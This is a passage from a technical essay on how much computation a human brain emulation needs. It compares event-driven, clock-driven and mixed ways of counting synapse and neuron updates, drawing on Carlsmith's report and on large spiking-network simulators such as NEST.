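In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) gives a lower figure than the report he co-wrote. He says a digital neuron and its synapses usually need 1 to 10 million operations per second. For 86 billion neurons, that is roughly 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second. One operation per millisecond at each of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses would give the same range, but so would a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with one to several compartments and no synapses. The figure is therefore consistent with time-stepped accounting but isn't good evidence for it.

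Schons also describes a test of a basic human-scale model on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), which ran 120 times slower than real time. The connections between the processors slowed it down, so its speed is a poor guide to how many FLOPs the model needed.

### Spike counts that are really counts of time slots

Some estimates that look like spike counts are closer to Sandberg and Bostrom's method. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the total would fall if neurons fired less often.

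Kurzweil's total does not depend on how often neurons fire, since his 200 operations per second come from a connection's reset time. In 2005 he multiplied this rate by 10^14 connections to get about 10^16 "synaptic transactions" per second. He then allowed 1,000 calculations for each transaction, to cover complicated interactions in the dendrites, which gave an upper bound of 10^19 calculations per second. Carlsmith describes this as 1,000 calculations per spike. But at Carlsmith's own firing rates, that allowance across 10^14 connections would give only 10^16 to 10^17 calculations per second. The rest of Kurzweil's bound comes from time slots in which no spike arrives.

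John Fiala's 2007 estimate, which Carlsmith quotes from Sandberg and Bostrom's review, is a data rate instead of a number of operations. Fiala assumed 10^14 synapses, each updated every 10 milliseconds. Each synapse takes 16 bytes, with 48 bits to identify it, 36 bits for each of the two neurons it connects, and 8 bits for its state. Reading this data 100 times a second comes to 160,000 terabytes per second. The quoted result is 256,000, which matches 1.6 × 10^14 synapses, so the synapse count may have been rounded. At one operation per update, the total would be 10^16 operations per second, again regardless of the firing rate.

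These estimates are easy to mistake for spike counts because their long time slots give update rates close to the high firing rates that some older estimates assumed. Fiala's total of 10^16, for instance, equals Merkle's, but Merkle used ten times as many synapses and a tenth of the rate. Matching totals therefore don't show that the authors agree about how synapses work.

### Signals without events

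Event-driven accounting doesn't work for some signals in the brain because they aren't discrete events. At an electrical synapse, channels called gap junctions connect the insides of two cells, so charged atoms can flow between them. A signal crosses in a fraction of a millisecond, in either direction, and can be a voltage change far too small to cause a spike. Current flows whenever the two cells have different voltages, so a program can't identify a single moment when the signal arrives.

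Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models, told Carlsmith that a program can treat a gap junction as a connection that updates at every time step. With 1-millisecond steps, that is 1,000 updates per second, as many as 1,000 chemical synapses need if each receives one spike per second. In general, the two kinds of synapse need equally many updates when

gap junctions ÷ time step = chemical synapses × firing rate

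If chemical synapses are counted once per spike at 1 Hz and gap junctions once per 1-millisecond time step, the two require equal numbers of updates when there is one gap junction for every 1,000 chemical synapses. Carlsmith concludes that gap junctions would have to be about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses for their updates not to dominate. For 10^14 to 10^15 chemical synapses, the limit is 10^11 to 10^12 gap junctions, or one to ten per neuron. At 0.1 Hz, the limit is ten times lower.

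This assumes that a gap-junction update takes as many FLOPs as a spike. A simple update might take four FLOPs, one each to subtract one cell's voltage from the other's, multiply the difference by the strength of the connection, add the result to one cell and subtract it from the other. Gap junctions would then have to be 4,000 times rarer than chemical synapses if a spike at a chemical synapse takes one FLOP, but only 40 times rarer if it takes 100. The textbooks that Carlsmith cites say that electrical synapses are much rarer than chemical ones, but "much rarer" could mean a ratio above or below either of these limits.

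Gap junctions contribute to brain function. In the mouse retina, for instance, a network of electrically linked neurons registers the leading edge of a moving object. Larson thinks they could also produce complicated dynamics that take a lot of computation to model. Carlsmith's best guess is that including gap junctions would not raise the total much, mainly because experts tend to treat their role as minor.

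Even if gap junctions did dominate, the total could stay far below the time-stepped one. Suppose a brain has 10^15 chemical synapses, each updated only when a spike arrives, at an average of 1 Hz, and 10^12 gap junctions, each updated every millisecond. Each kind then needs 10^15 updates per second, so the gap junctions double the event-driven total. Updating every chemical synapse each millisecond as well would bring the total to about 10^18. Gap junctions alone would reach that figure only if they were as numerous as chemical synapses. They are a reason to use time steps for gap junctions, but not evidence that an idle chemical synapse needs any computation.

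Graded transmitter release raises a similar problem at chemical synapses. The retina's light-sensitive cells, which don't produce spikes, release transmitter continuously in amounts that depend on their voltage, and so do the bipolar cells that receive their signals. Counting only spikes would assign these synapses no computation, although everything a person sees passes through them. Updating them at every time step takes little computation, however. The retina has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. If each had as many as 1,000 output synapses and a program updated them all every millisecond, the total would be 10^14 operations per second.

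Graded release would matter more if it were common throughout the brain, but the examples Carlsmith found are mostly from early sensory systems and invertebrates. In neurons that do spike, small voltage changes can also alter how much transmitter a spike releases. In most studies of this effect, the voltage change had to last from 100 milliseconds to several seconds, and it fades as it travels along the axon. The voltage change also acts through the next spike, so a program might be able to wait until that spike to compute its effect.

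### Caution and best guesses

The argument from ignorance supports a large budget, but it doesn't make that budget the most likely one. On learning, Carlsmith grants that nobody knows enough to rule out very high requirements, but he says this is different from having reason to expect them. He also separates how to do neuroscience from how to bet on what it will eventually find. Larson's advice to start from the worst case may be sensible for someone planning a simulation, who would otherwise risk leaving out something essential. But someone who wants the most probable number has to weigh the chance that the extra detail is unnecessary.

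The argument also has no obvious stopping point. If ignorance is a reason to update every synapse every millisecond, it is also a reason to update every protein inside the synapse, and to do so more often. Sandberg and Bostrom's table continues this way up to 10^43 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues say that neither of their models gives a true upper bound, since both leave out chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons, glial cells, and the long-term changes needed to form new memories. Anyone who stops at 10^18 FLOP/s is already assuming that most of the brain's chemistry can be left out, and needs a reason to include the state of idle synapses.

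Which estimate counts as cautious also depends on its use. A high estimate helps someone buying a computer avoid one that is too small. In a forecast of when computers will match the brain, a high estimate gives a later date, which is not cautious for anyone worried about being unprepared. By Sandberg and Bostrom's rule of about five years for each factor of ten, an estimate 1,000 times too high makes the forecast about 15 years too late.

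A budget as large as 10^18 FLOP/s offers some protection, whatever idle synapses do. With 10^15 synapses and a firing rate of 1 Hz, it allows 1,000 FLOPs per spike, ten times Carlsmith's high-end allowance. Even if a program can skip every synapse that isn't receiving a spike, the extra compute could cover spike effects that are more complicated than he expects.

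## Mixed accounting: events at synapses, time steps at neurons

Several of the largest simulations of spiking neurons update every neuron at each time step but process a synapse only when a spike arrives there. Ananthanarayanan and Modha (2007), in *Anatomy of a Cortical Simulator*, list this among the methods that made C2, IBM's simulator of the cortex, efficient enough for large networks. The 2009 IBM simulation that Carlsmith cites also used C2, with steps of about 1 millisecond. NEST, an open-source simulator that many neuroscientists use, works the same way.

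In an estimate based on such a program, the choice of neuron model matters as much as the number of synapses. With some models, the total is as high as it would be if every synapse were counted every millisecond.

### The simulation loop

In outline, the program repeats five steps:

1. Advance every neuron by one time step, using the input that has reached it.
2. Find the neurons whose voltage has crossed the threshold, record a spike for each, and reset their voltages.
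3. Look up the outgoing synapses of the neurons that spiked, and schedule an arrival at each synapse after the delay for that connection.
4. Take the arrivals that are now due, and add each synapse's weight to the input of the receiving neuron.
5. Move the clock forward by one step and start again.

Only the first two steps involve the whole network, and they operate on neurons, not synapses. Take a brain of 10^11 neurons with 10,000 synapses each, an average firing rate of 1 Hz and a time step of 1 millisecond. In a typical time step, 10^8 neurons spike, reaching 10^12 synapses. The program does nothing at the other 99.9% of the 10^15 synapses.

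Delays need little extra work. Brette and colleagues describe a common method in which the program keeps a ring of lists, one for each future time step up to the longest delay. It puts each arrival in the list for the step when it is due and empties that list when the step comes. The program stores and retrieves each arrival once, so the work depends on the number of spikes and not on the length of the time step.

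Real simulators divide the loop in different ways. *Distributed simulation of polychronous and plastic spiking neural networks* (Paolucci, Ammendola and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulator whose loop has seven stages, and only the last covers every neuron. The other six handle neurons that have just spiked or synapses that those spikes affect. Because the synapses learn, the program visits a synapse both when a spike arrives and when the receiving neuron fires. That roughly doubles the number of visits, but spikes still trigger them.

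NEST spreads the work over many computers. *Continuous benchmarking* (Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues, 2026) divides each cycle into four phases. Each computer advances its own neurons (update), gathers their spikes into a buffer (collocation), exchanges spikes with the other computers (communication), and passes the spikes it receives to the synapses it holds (delivery). NEST places all spikes on a fixed grid of time steps, but none of the four phases updates idle synapses.

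A synapse doesn't even have to exist in the computer's memory between spikes. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of 100 trillion synapses with fixed targets, weights and delays. Their program generates these values at random from a stored seed, so it can discard them and generate the same ones again whenever the sending neuron spikes. In a test on a small part of the network, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of what a conventional format needed. The method relies on the values staying fixed, so a synapse that learns would need at least some stored record of its changes.

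### What the two methods cost

For the clock-driven loop, Brette and colleagues give the formula

cost per second = (c_U × N ÷ dt) + (c_P × F × N × p)

As before, N is the number of neurons, F their average firing rate and p their average number of synapses, while dt is the time step in seconds. The constant c_U is the computation needed to update one neuron once, and c_P is the computation needed to pass one spike across one synapse. "Per second" means per second of biological time, however long the computer takes. Delays add another term, c_D × F × N × p, where c_D is the small amount of computation needed to store and retrieve one arrival.

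The formula assumes that the number of variables the program updates at each tick grows with the number of neurons, not the number of synapses. This is possible even if the response to a spike fades gradually, because the program can keep a running total for each neuron of the current from all its synapses of one type, and let that total fade. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) estimate in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* that keeping one total for excitatory synapses and one for inhibitory synapses adds about eight FLOPs to each neuron step.

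A fully event-driven program has no ticks and jumps from one event to the next. Its cost is approximately

cost per second = (c_U + c_S + c_Q) × F × N × p

The new constants are c_S, the computation needed to work out when a neuron will next spike, and c_Q, the computation needed to keep the queue of future events in order. There is no longer a time step, so greater precision in time doesn't require more updates. But every arrival now triggers a full neuron update, whereas in the clock-driven loop it triggers little more than an addition.

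The constant c_U may also be larger for an event-driven program. With a fixed step and a simple neuron model, a program can calculate the voltage decay per step once and reuse it. An event-driven program has to calculate the decay separately for each gap between events, because the gaps vary.

Subtracting one formula from the other shows when the fully event-driven program needs less work. If c_U is the same in both, the condition is

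F × p × dt < c_U ÷ (c_U + c_S + c_Q − c_P)

The left side is the average number of spikes a neuron receives in one time step. The right side is less than one whenever predicting the next spike and managing the queue take more computation than a simple addition, which they normally do. So full event-driving can save computation only if a neuron receives less than one spike per step on average.

### Why neurons stay on the clock

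Neurons in the cortex often don't meet that condition. Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025), in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, use a firing rate of about 3 Hz, a typical recorded value for human cortex, and a time step of 0.1 milliseconds. At that rate, a single synapse receives a spike about once every 3,000 steps. A neuron with 10,000 incoming synapses receives a spike roughly every 0.03 milliseconds, or about three per step. Updating the neuron for every incoming spike would therefore take about three times as many updates as updating it once per time step.

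The mixed method skips the thousands of time steps in which no spike reaches a synapse, and it uses a single update for all the spikes that reach a neuron in the same time step.

The case for clock-driven updates is weaker at lower firing rates, and Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues note that true rates may be below 3 Hz. Lennie's energy-based figures of 0.16 Hz and 17,500 synapses per neuron imply that each neuron receives 2,800 spikes per second, or one every 0.36 milliseconds. Event-driven neurons would then need a little over a quarter as many updates as clock-driven ones with 0.1-millisecond steps, but 2.8 times as many with 1-millisecond steps. At the bottom of Carlsmith's ranges, with 1,000 synapses per neuron and 0.1 Hz, a neuron receives only 100 spikes per second, so an event-driven neuron would need 90% fewer updates even with 1-millisecond steps.

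Fewer updates don't guarantee less work, because each one requires extra computation for prediction and the queue. Exact event-driven simulation is also impossible for some neuron models, because the program has to calculate a neuron's state at an arbitrary later time directly from a formula. Brette and colleagues note that no such formula exists for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. A clock-driven program can run any model. The mixed method is therefore a sensible default for a large simulation, but this doesn't mean that a brain with low firing rates needs an update for every neuron at every millisecond.

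### When neurons need more computation than synapses

One of the experts Carlsmith consulted, Barak Pearlmutter, expected firing decisions to need negligible computation because synapses far outnumber neurons. Under mixed accounting, however, the neurons do more arithmetic whenever the first term of the clock-driven formula is larger than the second:

c_U × N ÷ dt > c_P × F × N × p

The number of neurons appears on both sides and cancels. Rearranging what remains gives

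F × p × dt < c_U ÷ c_P

Suppose one neuron update takes as much computation as k spike deliveries. Neuron updates then account for more computation than synaptic events if a neuron receives fewer than k spikes per time step. Brain size makes no difference if the number of synapses per neuron stays the same.

For example, suppose 10^11 neurons have 10^4 synapses each and fire at 1 Hz. Let the time step be 1 millisecond, and let a neuron update take 13 FLOPs and a spike delivery one. The two parts are then

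neurons: 13 × 10^11 × 1,000 = 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

synapses: 1 × 1 × 10^11 × 10^4 = 10^15 FLOP/s

Each neuron receives ten spikes per step, just under the 13 needed for synapses and neurons to require equal computation. Either a firing rate of 1.3 Hz or 13,000 synapses per neuron would make them equal. If the step were 0.1 milliseconds and each update still took 13 FLOPs, the neurons would need 13 times as much computation as the synapses.

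This also makes the mixed total less sensitive to the firing rate. If the rate in the example falls from 1 Hz to 0.1 Hz, the synapses' part falls by 90%, but the total falls by only about 40%, from 2.3 × 10^15 to 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If each neuron also had only 1,000 synapses, the synapses would need 10^13 FLOP/s, but the neurons would still need 1.3 × 10^15. A simulation that updates neurons of this kind every millisecond therefore can't reach the low end of the event-driven range, however low the firing rate.

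### A crossover in network size

Bossard and colleagues use the same split between neurons and synapses, but find that the network's size determines which part needs more computation. They assume that any neuron connects to any other with a fixed probability of 0.1. They call this probability p, but in Brette and colleagues' formulas p is a number of synapses. Each neuron in a network of N neurons then has 0.1 × N synapses, so the computation for synapses grows with the square of N, while the computation for neurons grows in proportion to N. Above a certain network size, the synapses need more computation than the neurons.

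With a firing rate of 5 Hz and two FLOPs per spike delivery, the crossover above which synapses take more computation than neurons comes at 5,000 neurons for the simplest model and 1.2 million for the most complex. These crossovers can't be applied to the human brain, because they assume a connection probability of 0.1. Among 10^11 neurons, that would give each neuron 10^10 synapses, at least a million times more than it has. The probability is meant for a single network of modest size, and Bossard and colleagues note that the computation at synapses grows only in proportion to the number of neurons if the number of synapses per neuron is fixed.

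Their crossover sizes are still useful when converted into synapses per neuron. Multiplying each size by 0.1 gives the number of synapses per neuron at which the two parts are equal at 5 Hz. At 1 Hz, that number is five times as high.

| Neuron model | FLOPs per step | Time step | Crossover network size, 5 Hz | Synapses per neuron at crossover, 5 Hz | Synapses per neuron at crossover, 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
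| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 1 ms | 5,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | 1,300 | 6,500 |
| Adaptive exponential | 28 | 0.1 ms | 280,000 | 28,000 | 140,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | 120,000 | 600,000 |

The leaky integrate-and-fire model adds up a neuron's input, lets some of it leak away, and produces a spike when the total reaches a threshold. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable, which lets it reproduce many more firing patterns. The adaptive exponential model also has two variables but describes the start of a spike more realistically.

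At 1 Hz, the thresholds for the two simpler models fall inside the usual range of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, so either the synapses or the neurons could need more computation. For the other two models, the neurons need more at any plausible number of synapses, partly because of the shorter time step. A Hodgkin-Huxley step takes 24 times as many FLOPs as an integrate-and-fire step, and because the steps are ten times shorter, a second of simulated activity takes 240 times as many. Bossard and colleagues chose these time steps to match earlier comparisons, and they warn that other ways of solving the equations might allow different ones.

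### How much a firing decision might take

Most of these operation counts go back to a 2004 comparison of neuron models by Eugene Izhikevich, which Carlsmith relies on but says he hasn't verified. Izhikevich counted about 5 FLOPs per millisecond for a basic integrate-and-fire neuron, 13 for his own model and 1,200 for Hodgkin-Huxley. The Hodgkin-Huxley figure is based on 120 FLOPs per 0.1-millisecond step and assumes that an exponential takes ten operations. For Izhikevich's model, Paolucci and colleagues instead give a range of 13 to 26 operations per millisecond.

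Izhikevich used the comparison to argue for his model. It needs only a few more operations than a basic integrate-and-fire neuron and reproduces some common behaviour that the simpler model can't, such as firing more slowly as a stimulus continues. Carlsmith thinks some of this behaviour may matter for what the brain does, and he treats the Izhikevich model as a reasonable default.

His budgets for firing decisions cover a much wider range of models. The table below scales each budget to 10^11 neurons. The last column compares the result with 10^15 FLOP/s, the synapses' share in the example above.

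| Basis for the estimate | FLOPs per neuron | Time step | Total for 10^11 neurons, FLOP/s | Approximate multiple of the synapses' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, a simple unit from artificial neural networks | 1 per step | 10 ms | 10^13 | 0.01 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 per ms | 1 ms | 10^15 | 1 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, one compartment | 120 per 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms | 10^17 | 100 |
| Deep network trained to imitate a detailed cortical neuron | 10^7 per ms | 1 ms | 10^21 | 1 million |
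| Detailed model of a cortical neuron with its dendrites | 10^10 per ms? | not given | 10^24? | 1 billion |

The question marks are Carlsmith's. He got the last row by scaling up the row above it, after the deep network's developers reported that it ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model. Both rows depend on how much computation dendrites perform, which he considers the largest uncertainty about firing decisions.

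Carlsmith uses the Hodgkin-Huxley total as the top of his range. He thinks that model is probably more than enough, partly because simpler models have predicted the spikes of real neurons fairly well in some experiments. He admits that many of those experiments used isolated tissue or artificial input. He also says a program might not have to compute a firing decision at every step, which would lower all the totals.

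Depending on the neuron model, a mixed estimate can be close to either the event-driven or the time-stepped estimates. With the Izhikevich model, the example above comes to 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, close to the event-driven figure of 10^15. With Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, it comes to 1.2 × 10^17, within the usual time-stepped range of 10^17 to 10^18. A mixed estimate can therefore be large even though it counts no computation for idle synapses.

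The method of counting synapses also matters less with a complex neuron model. In the same example, counting every synapse at every millisecond would add about 10^18 FLOP/s. That is more than 400 times the mixed total with Izhikevich neurons, but only about eight times the mixed total with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. If each neuron needed as much computation as the deep network in the table, the synapses would hardly affect the total under either method.

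### Where large simulations spend their time

Measured running times differ from the operation counts. In NEST, handling spikes has often taken longer than updating neurons. Vogelsang and colleagues compared versions 3.5 and 3.8 on a supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. The changes between these versions mainly sped up spike handling. In a standard test network with about 11,000 synapses per neuron, spike delivery time fell by 45% and total simulation time by 26%. If the other phases took as long as before, delivery must have accounted for about 58% of the total time in the old version and 43% in the new one.

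A second test used a model of a small patch of cortex. The time for gathering spikes into buffers fell by 76%, delivery time again fell by 45%, and the total fell by 60%. For the total to fall that far without faster neuron updates or communication, gathering and delivery must have taken at least 79% of the original time, which leaves at most about a fifth for neuron updates. These shares are rough because they come from percentage changes over a range of machine sizes, but they still indicate that neuron updates were the smaller part.

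A third test used a model of the areas of macaque cortex involved in vision. Delivery was the main obstacle to running the old version on more computers. In the new version, communication between the computers became relatively more important.

Paolucci and colleagues report their running times per hertz of average firing rate, which makes sense only if the time rises roughly in proportion to the number of spikes. One of their networks had 8 million Izhikevich neurons with 200 synapses each, firing at 22.5 Hz. Simulating one second of its activity took 115 seconds on 128 processor cores, or about 1,000 clock cycles per synaptic event. Each event needs only a few arithmetic operations. The neuron updates and the learning at synapses, which are included in the figure, can explain only a small part of it.

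This is probably because delivering a spike takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory access. The synapses of one sending neuron lead to receiving neurons scattered across the network, so the computer keeps fetching small pieces of data from different places in memory. Bossard and colleagues assume that each delivery moves 32 bytes. By their counting method, updating an Izhikevich neuron also moves 32 bytes, because the program reads and writes two 8-byte variables. In the example with ten arrivals per neuron per step, deliveries make up 91% of the data moved but only 43% of the FLOPs. These figures are counts of the program's operations, not measurements of a real memory system, but they show how spike delivery can take most of the time without requiring most of the arithmetic.

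The human-scale simulation by Feng and colleagues, among the largest so far, has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. It ran on 18,432 computers of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen at a sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of their theoretical peak. Feng and colleagues say that spike delivery is limited mainly by memory and involves much less computation per memory access than neuron updates do. Most of their improvements concern delivery, communication and storage. The computation time of about 2,900 seconds includes both neuron updates and spike delivery.

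The network averages about 1,160 synapses per neuron. If the neurons fired at 1 Hz, neuron updates would account for about two thirds of the arithmetic with 1-millisecond steps and about 95% with 0.1-millisecond steps, based on Bossard and colleagues' operation counts. An earlier human-scale simulation from 2024, which Feng and colleagues cite, had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron. Both networks are at or below the bottom of the usual range for synapses per neuron, which increases the share of arithmetic spent on neuron updates. A simulation with 10,000 synapses per neuron would spend a larger share on synapses.

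The sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s is the speed at which the computers worked, not an estimate of what a brain needs. A faster machine running the same model would give a higher number. To convert the speed into a requirement, one would also need to know how much biological time the run covered, which Feng and colleagues don't state.

The same caution applies to a 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Feng and colleagues report that it used 145,728 computers, ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and included 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, or about 2,900 synapses per neuron. Even if updating a neuron took no more work than updating one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment, the neurons would account for more than 99% of the arithmetic at an average firing rate of 1 Hz.

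## Does a synapse need computing between spikes?

Large simulators update a synapse only when a spike reaches it, although a real synapse keeps changing between spikes. Skipping the updates in between loses nothing if the change follows a known rule and nothing else in the model affects or depends on it before the next spike. The program can then calculate the synapse's current state when that spike arrives, which is called a deferred update.

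Carlsmith points out that adding zero changes nothing. This is enough to show that a synapse needs no computing between spikes if its weight is fixed and its whole effect happens at once, but not if its current fades slowly or its strength changes.

### One exponential instead of 1,000 multiplications

A synapse's conductance measures how easily current flows through the channels that the transmitter has opened. Many models let it jump when a spike arrives and then decay exponentially, so that it loses the same fraction of its value every millisecond. If the conductance is g just after a spike, then after a time Δ it is

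g × e^(−Δ/τ)

where the time constant, τ, is how long it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value.

Suppose a synapse receives one spike per second. With 1-millisecond steps, a time-stepped program multiplies the conductance by the same number 1,000 times before the next spike, while a deferred update multiplies it once, by the exponential for the whole second. The results are equal, apart from rounding. If the time constant is 500 milliseconds, each step leaves 99.8% of the value, and both methods leave 13.5% after one second.

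The deferred update takes about 12 FLOPs instead of 1,000, counting ten for an exponential (Izhikevich's figure), one for a division and one for a multiplication. That is a reduction of about 80-fold, not 1,000-fold. The reduction is large at firing rates of 1 Hz or below but disappears at about 80 Hz, where only 12 steps separate one spike from the next. Twelve FLOPs per spike is well within Carlsmith's allowance of 1 to 100.

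A program can also avoid computing exponentials while it runs. In *Event-Driven Simulation Scheme for Spiking Neural Networks Using Lookup Tables*, Ros, Carrillo and colleagues (2006) calculate the decay in advance and store the results, so an update needs only a lookup and a multiplication.

### Thousands of conductances in one variable

Conductances affect the receiving neuron's voltage throughout the gap between spikes, so the formula alone doesn't solve the problem for them. If a program updates the neuron every millisecond, it needs the combined conductance of all 10,000 synapses every millisecond, and it can't put off computing each synapse's conductance until that synapse's next spike.

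It can add the conductances together instead. If two synapses have conductances of 3 and 5 units and both lose 10% in a step, they fall to 2.7 and 4.5, which add up to 7.2. Taking 10% off the total of 8 also gives 7.2. Brette and colleagues show that this works for any number of synapses. A neuron with n synapses starts with n + 1 equations, one for its voltage and one for each conductance. These reduce to one equation for the voltage and one for the total conductance g:

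τ × dg/dt = −g

When a spike arrives, the program adds that synapse's weight to g. The reduced equations are mathematically equivalent to the originals only if the synapses have the same time constant, each decays in proportion to its current value, and the jump at each spike does not depend on the synapse's state.

Excitatory and inhibitory synapses usually have different time constants, so a neuron needs a separate total for each type. Ros and colleagues' model of granule cells, which are small neurons in the cerebellum, uses 0.5 milliseconds for excitation and 10 milliseconds for inhibition. Modeling a response's gradual rise as well as its fall takes more variables, but the neuron's synapses can share those too. Ros and colleagues compared responses with and without the gradual rise and found almost no difference in the voltage.

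For 10^15 synapses, updating every conductance each millisecond takes 10^18 multiplications per second. Updating two totals for each of 10^11 neurons instead takes 2 × 10^14 multiplications per second. If each synapse receives spikes at 1 Hz, adding them to the totals takes another 10^15 additions per second. Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOPs per synaptic response also seem high if responses are summed, since he counted each one separately.

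Some simulators keep the conductances separate but skip those that have faded. Natschläger (2003) describes this method in *Event driven simulation*, from the manual for the simulator CSIM. The program stops updating a synapse five time constants after its last spike, when less than 1% of the response remains. This sped up simulations of large networks by an average factor of only two to three.

The gain was small because the neurons fired at about 30 Hz. With a typical time constant of 3 milliseconds, a synapse stays active for 15 milliseconds after a spike, and the next spike comes after an average of 33 milliseconds. The synapse is active 45% of the time if spikes are regular and 36% if they are random, which would reduce the updates by a factor of 2.2 to 2.8. At 1 Hz, it would be active 1.5% of the time, so the same method would skip more than 98% of the updates.

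### Changes in strength that depend on spikes

Some synaptic variables have no effect until the next spike, so their updates are easier to defer than those of conductances. In the Tsodyks-Markram model of short-term plasticity, a spike's effect depends on the synapse's resources, x, and on a release probability, u, which each spike raises. Between spikes, x recovers towards one and u falls back towards zero, both exponentially.

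*Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) uses this model with time constants of 500 milliseconds for x and 20 for u. If a spike leaves the variables at x₀ and u₀, their values Δ milliseconds later are

x = 1 − (1 − x₀) × e^(−Δ/500)

u = u₀ × e^(−Δ/20)

If the spike uses up half the resources, x recovers to 0.59 after 100 milliseconds and 0.93 after a second. The next spike will have a weaker effect, and a program can calculate how much weaker with two exponentials and a few other operations, or about 30 FLOPs. In the robot's network, x and u belong to the sending neuron, so the program needs to calculate them only once per spike. Synapses with different time constants would need their own variables, but the program could still wait until the next spike to update them.

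Facilitation, a temporary strengthening of a synapse after a spike, can last much longer than it does in that network. *The role of synaptic facilitation in coincidence spike detection* gives a typical time constant of 530 milliseconds, so about 15% of the effect remains after a second. The longer duration doesn't add computation, because the formula takes the same number of FLOPs for any time constant.

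Many models of lasting change also depend only on spikes. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on when the sending and receiving neurons spike. *Event-based update of synapses in voltage-based learning rules* (Stapmanns, Hahne and colleagues, 2020) writes the weight change between any two moments as a sum with one term for each spike from either neuron. If both neurons fire at 1 Hz, the sum has about two terms per second, compared with 1,000 updates per second when using 1 ms time steps.

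NEST stores the receiving neuron's spike times and calculates their effect on a synapse when the next spike arrives at that synapse. Some versions of STDP also use the receiving neuron's voltage at the moment of a spike, which only requires looking up one more value.

### Learning rules that use the voltage at every step

Other learning rules depend on the receiving neuron's voltage between spikes as well. A program can't predict that voltage from the last spike at one synapse, because the voltage also depends on thousands of other inputs. But the program can store the voltages as it simulates the neuron and use them later.

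Stapmanns and colleagues analysed three ways a program can apply such rules. It can update every synapse at every step, wait for a spike and then process the stored voltages, or integrate each stretch of the voltage history once and share the result among all the neuron's synapses. The table applies their formulas to one second of activity in a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, with 1-millisecond steps.

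| | Update at every step | Update at spikes from stored voltages | Update at spikes with shared integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the program runs a synapse's code | 10^7 | 10^4 | 10^4 |
| Weight-change computations | 10^7 | 10^7 | 10^3 |
| Changes to the stored history | 10^3 | 10^3 | up to 10^7 |

Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives does not necessarily reduce the arithmetic. If the program stores the voltages, it visits each synapse 1,000 times less often but has to compute 1,000 steps at each visit. An estimate that counted only the visits would miss nearly all the computation.

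Shared integration reduces the number of weight-change computations. It works for rules that multiply an exponentially decaying trace of the sending neuron's spikes by a quantity that depends only on the receiving neuron. The program must keep a partial result for each distinct time at which a synapse last received a spike, and update all these results whenever another spike arrives. The updates can take up to 10^7 operations in the example, although Stapmanns and colleagues say that each operation is often less work than a weight-change computation.

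For rules of this kind, a running integral could remove most of those operations too. If G(s) is the receiving neuron's factor at time s and τ is the time constant of the sending neuron's trace, the program can keep one integral for the whole neuron:

R(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−s/τ) × G(s) ds

For a synapse that receives spikes at times t₁ and t₂, the integral it needs is

e^(t₁/τ) × (R(t₂) − R(t₁))

Multiplying this by the sending neuron's trace just after the first spike gives the weight change. The program would have to restart the integral occasionally to limit rounding errors, but the work per spike would not grow with the number of steps. A rule can therefore use the voltage at every step without a computation at every synapse at every step. This method fails if the weight change depends on the current weight in a way that prevents the program from separating the two neurons' contributions.

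Stapmanns and colleagues tested two voltage-based rules in NEST. In the Clopath rule, a synapse can strengthen only when the receiving neuron's voltage and its recent average are both above certain thresholds, which happens around the neuron's own spikes. The program can ignore the rest of the voltage history when it computes strengthening. If the neuron fires once per second and strengthening is possible for 2 milliseconds per spike, the length of a spike in their model, the program has to compute it in only two of the 1,000 one-millisecond steps. To weaken a synapse, the rule needs the averaged voltage only when a spike arrives.

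The Urbanczik-Senn rule compares the receiving neuron's spikes with a firing rate predicted from the voltage in its dendrite. The difference is never zero, so the program can't skip any time steps.

The tests used 32 computers, with learning rates set to zero so that every method produced the same spikes. For the Clopath rule, one network had 1.92 million neurons with 100 synapses each, and the other had 154,000 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, which is typical of cortex. Updating synapses only at spikes was much faster than updating them at every time step in both networks, especially the one with 5,000 synapses per neuron. It was somewhat slower than STDP, but took the same order of magnitude of time. Shared integration reduced the time further only in the network with 100 synapses per neuron.

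For the Urbanczik-Senn rule, waiting for spikes to update synapses made little difference to speed. It was slightly slower than updating at every step in a network of 384,000 neurons with 100 synapses each, and slightly faster in one of 38,400 neurons with 5,000 synapses each. Shared integration was clearly faster in both networks. These results fit the table, since the Urbanczik-Senn rule uses all the stored voltages and the Clopath rule uses few of them.

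Stapmanns and colleagues also changed the Urbanczik-Senn rule so that it compared the neuron's spikes with random spikes drawn at the predicted rate. This made the rule 10 to 30 times faster, about as fast as STDP. The changed rule learned a simple task as well as the original, but they caution that this might not hold for more natural tasks. Because the rule itself changed, the speed-up doesn't show that the original could skip those steps.

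### Event-driven e-prop

Eligibility propagation, or e-prop, is a learning rule for spiking networks. At each synapse, it combines a trace of the sending neuron's spikes, a measure of how close the receiving neuron is to its threshold, and a signal based on the network's error. The original program updated every synapse at every step. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues wrote a version for NEST in which neurons still update at every step, but synapses update only when spikes arrive, using the stored signals.

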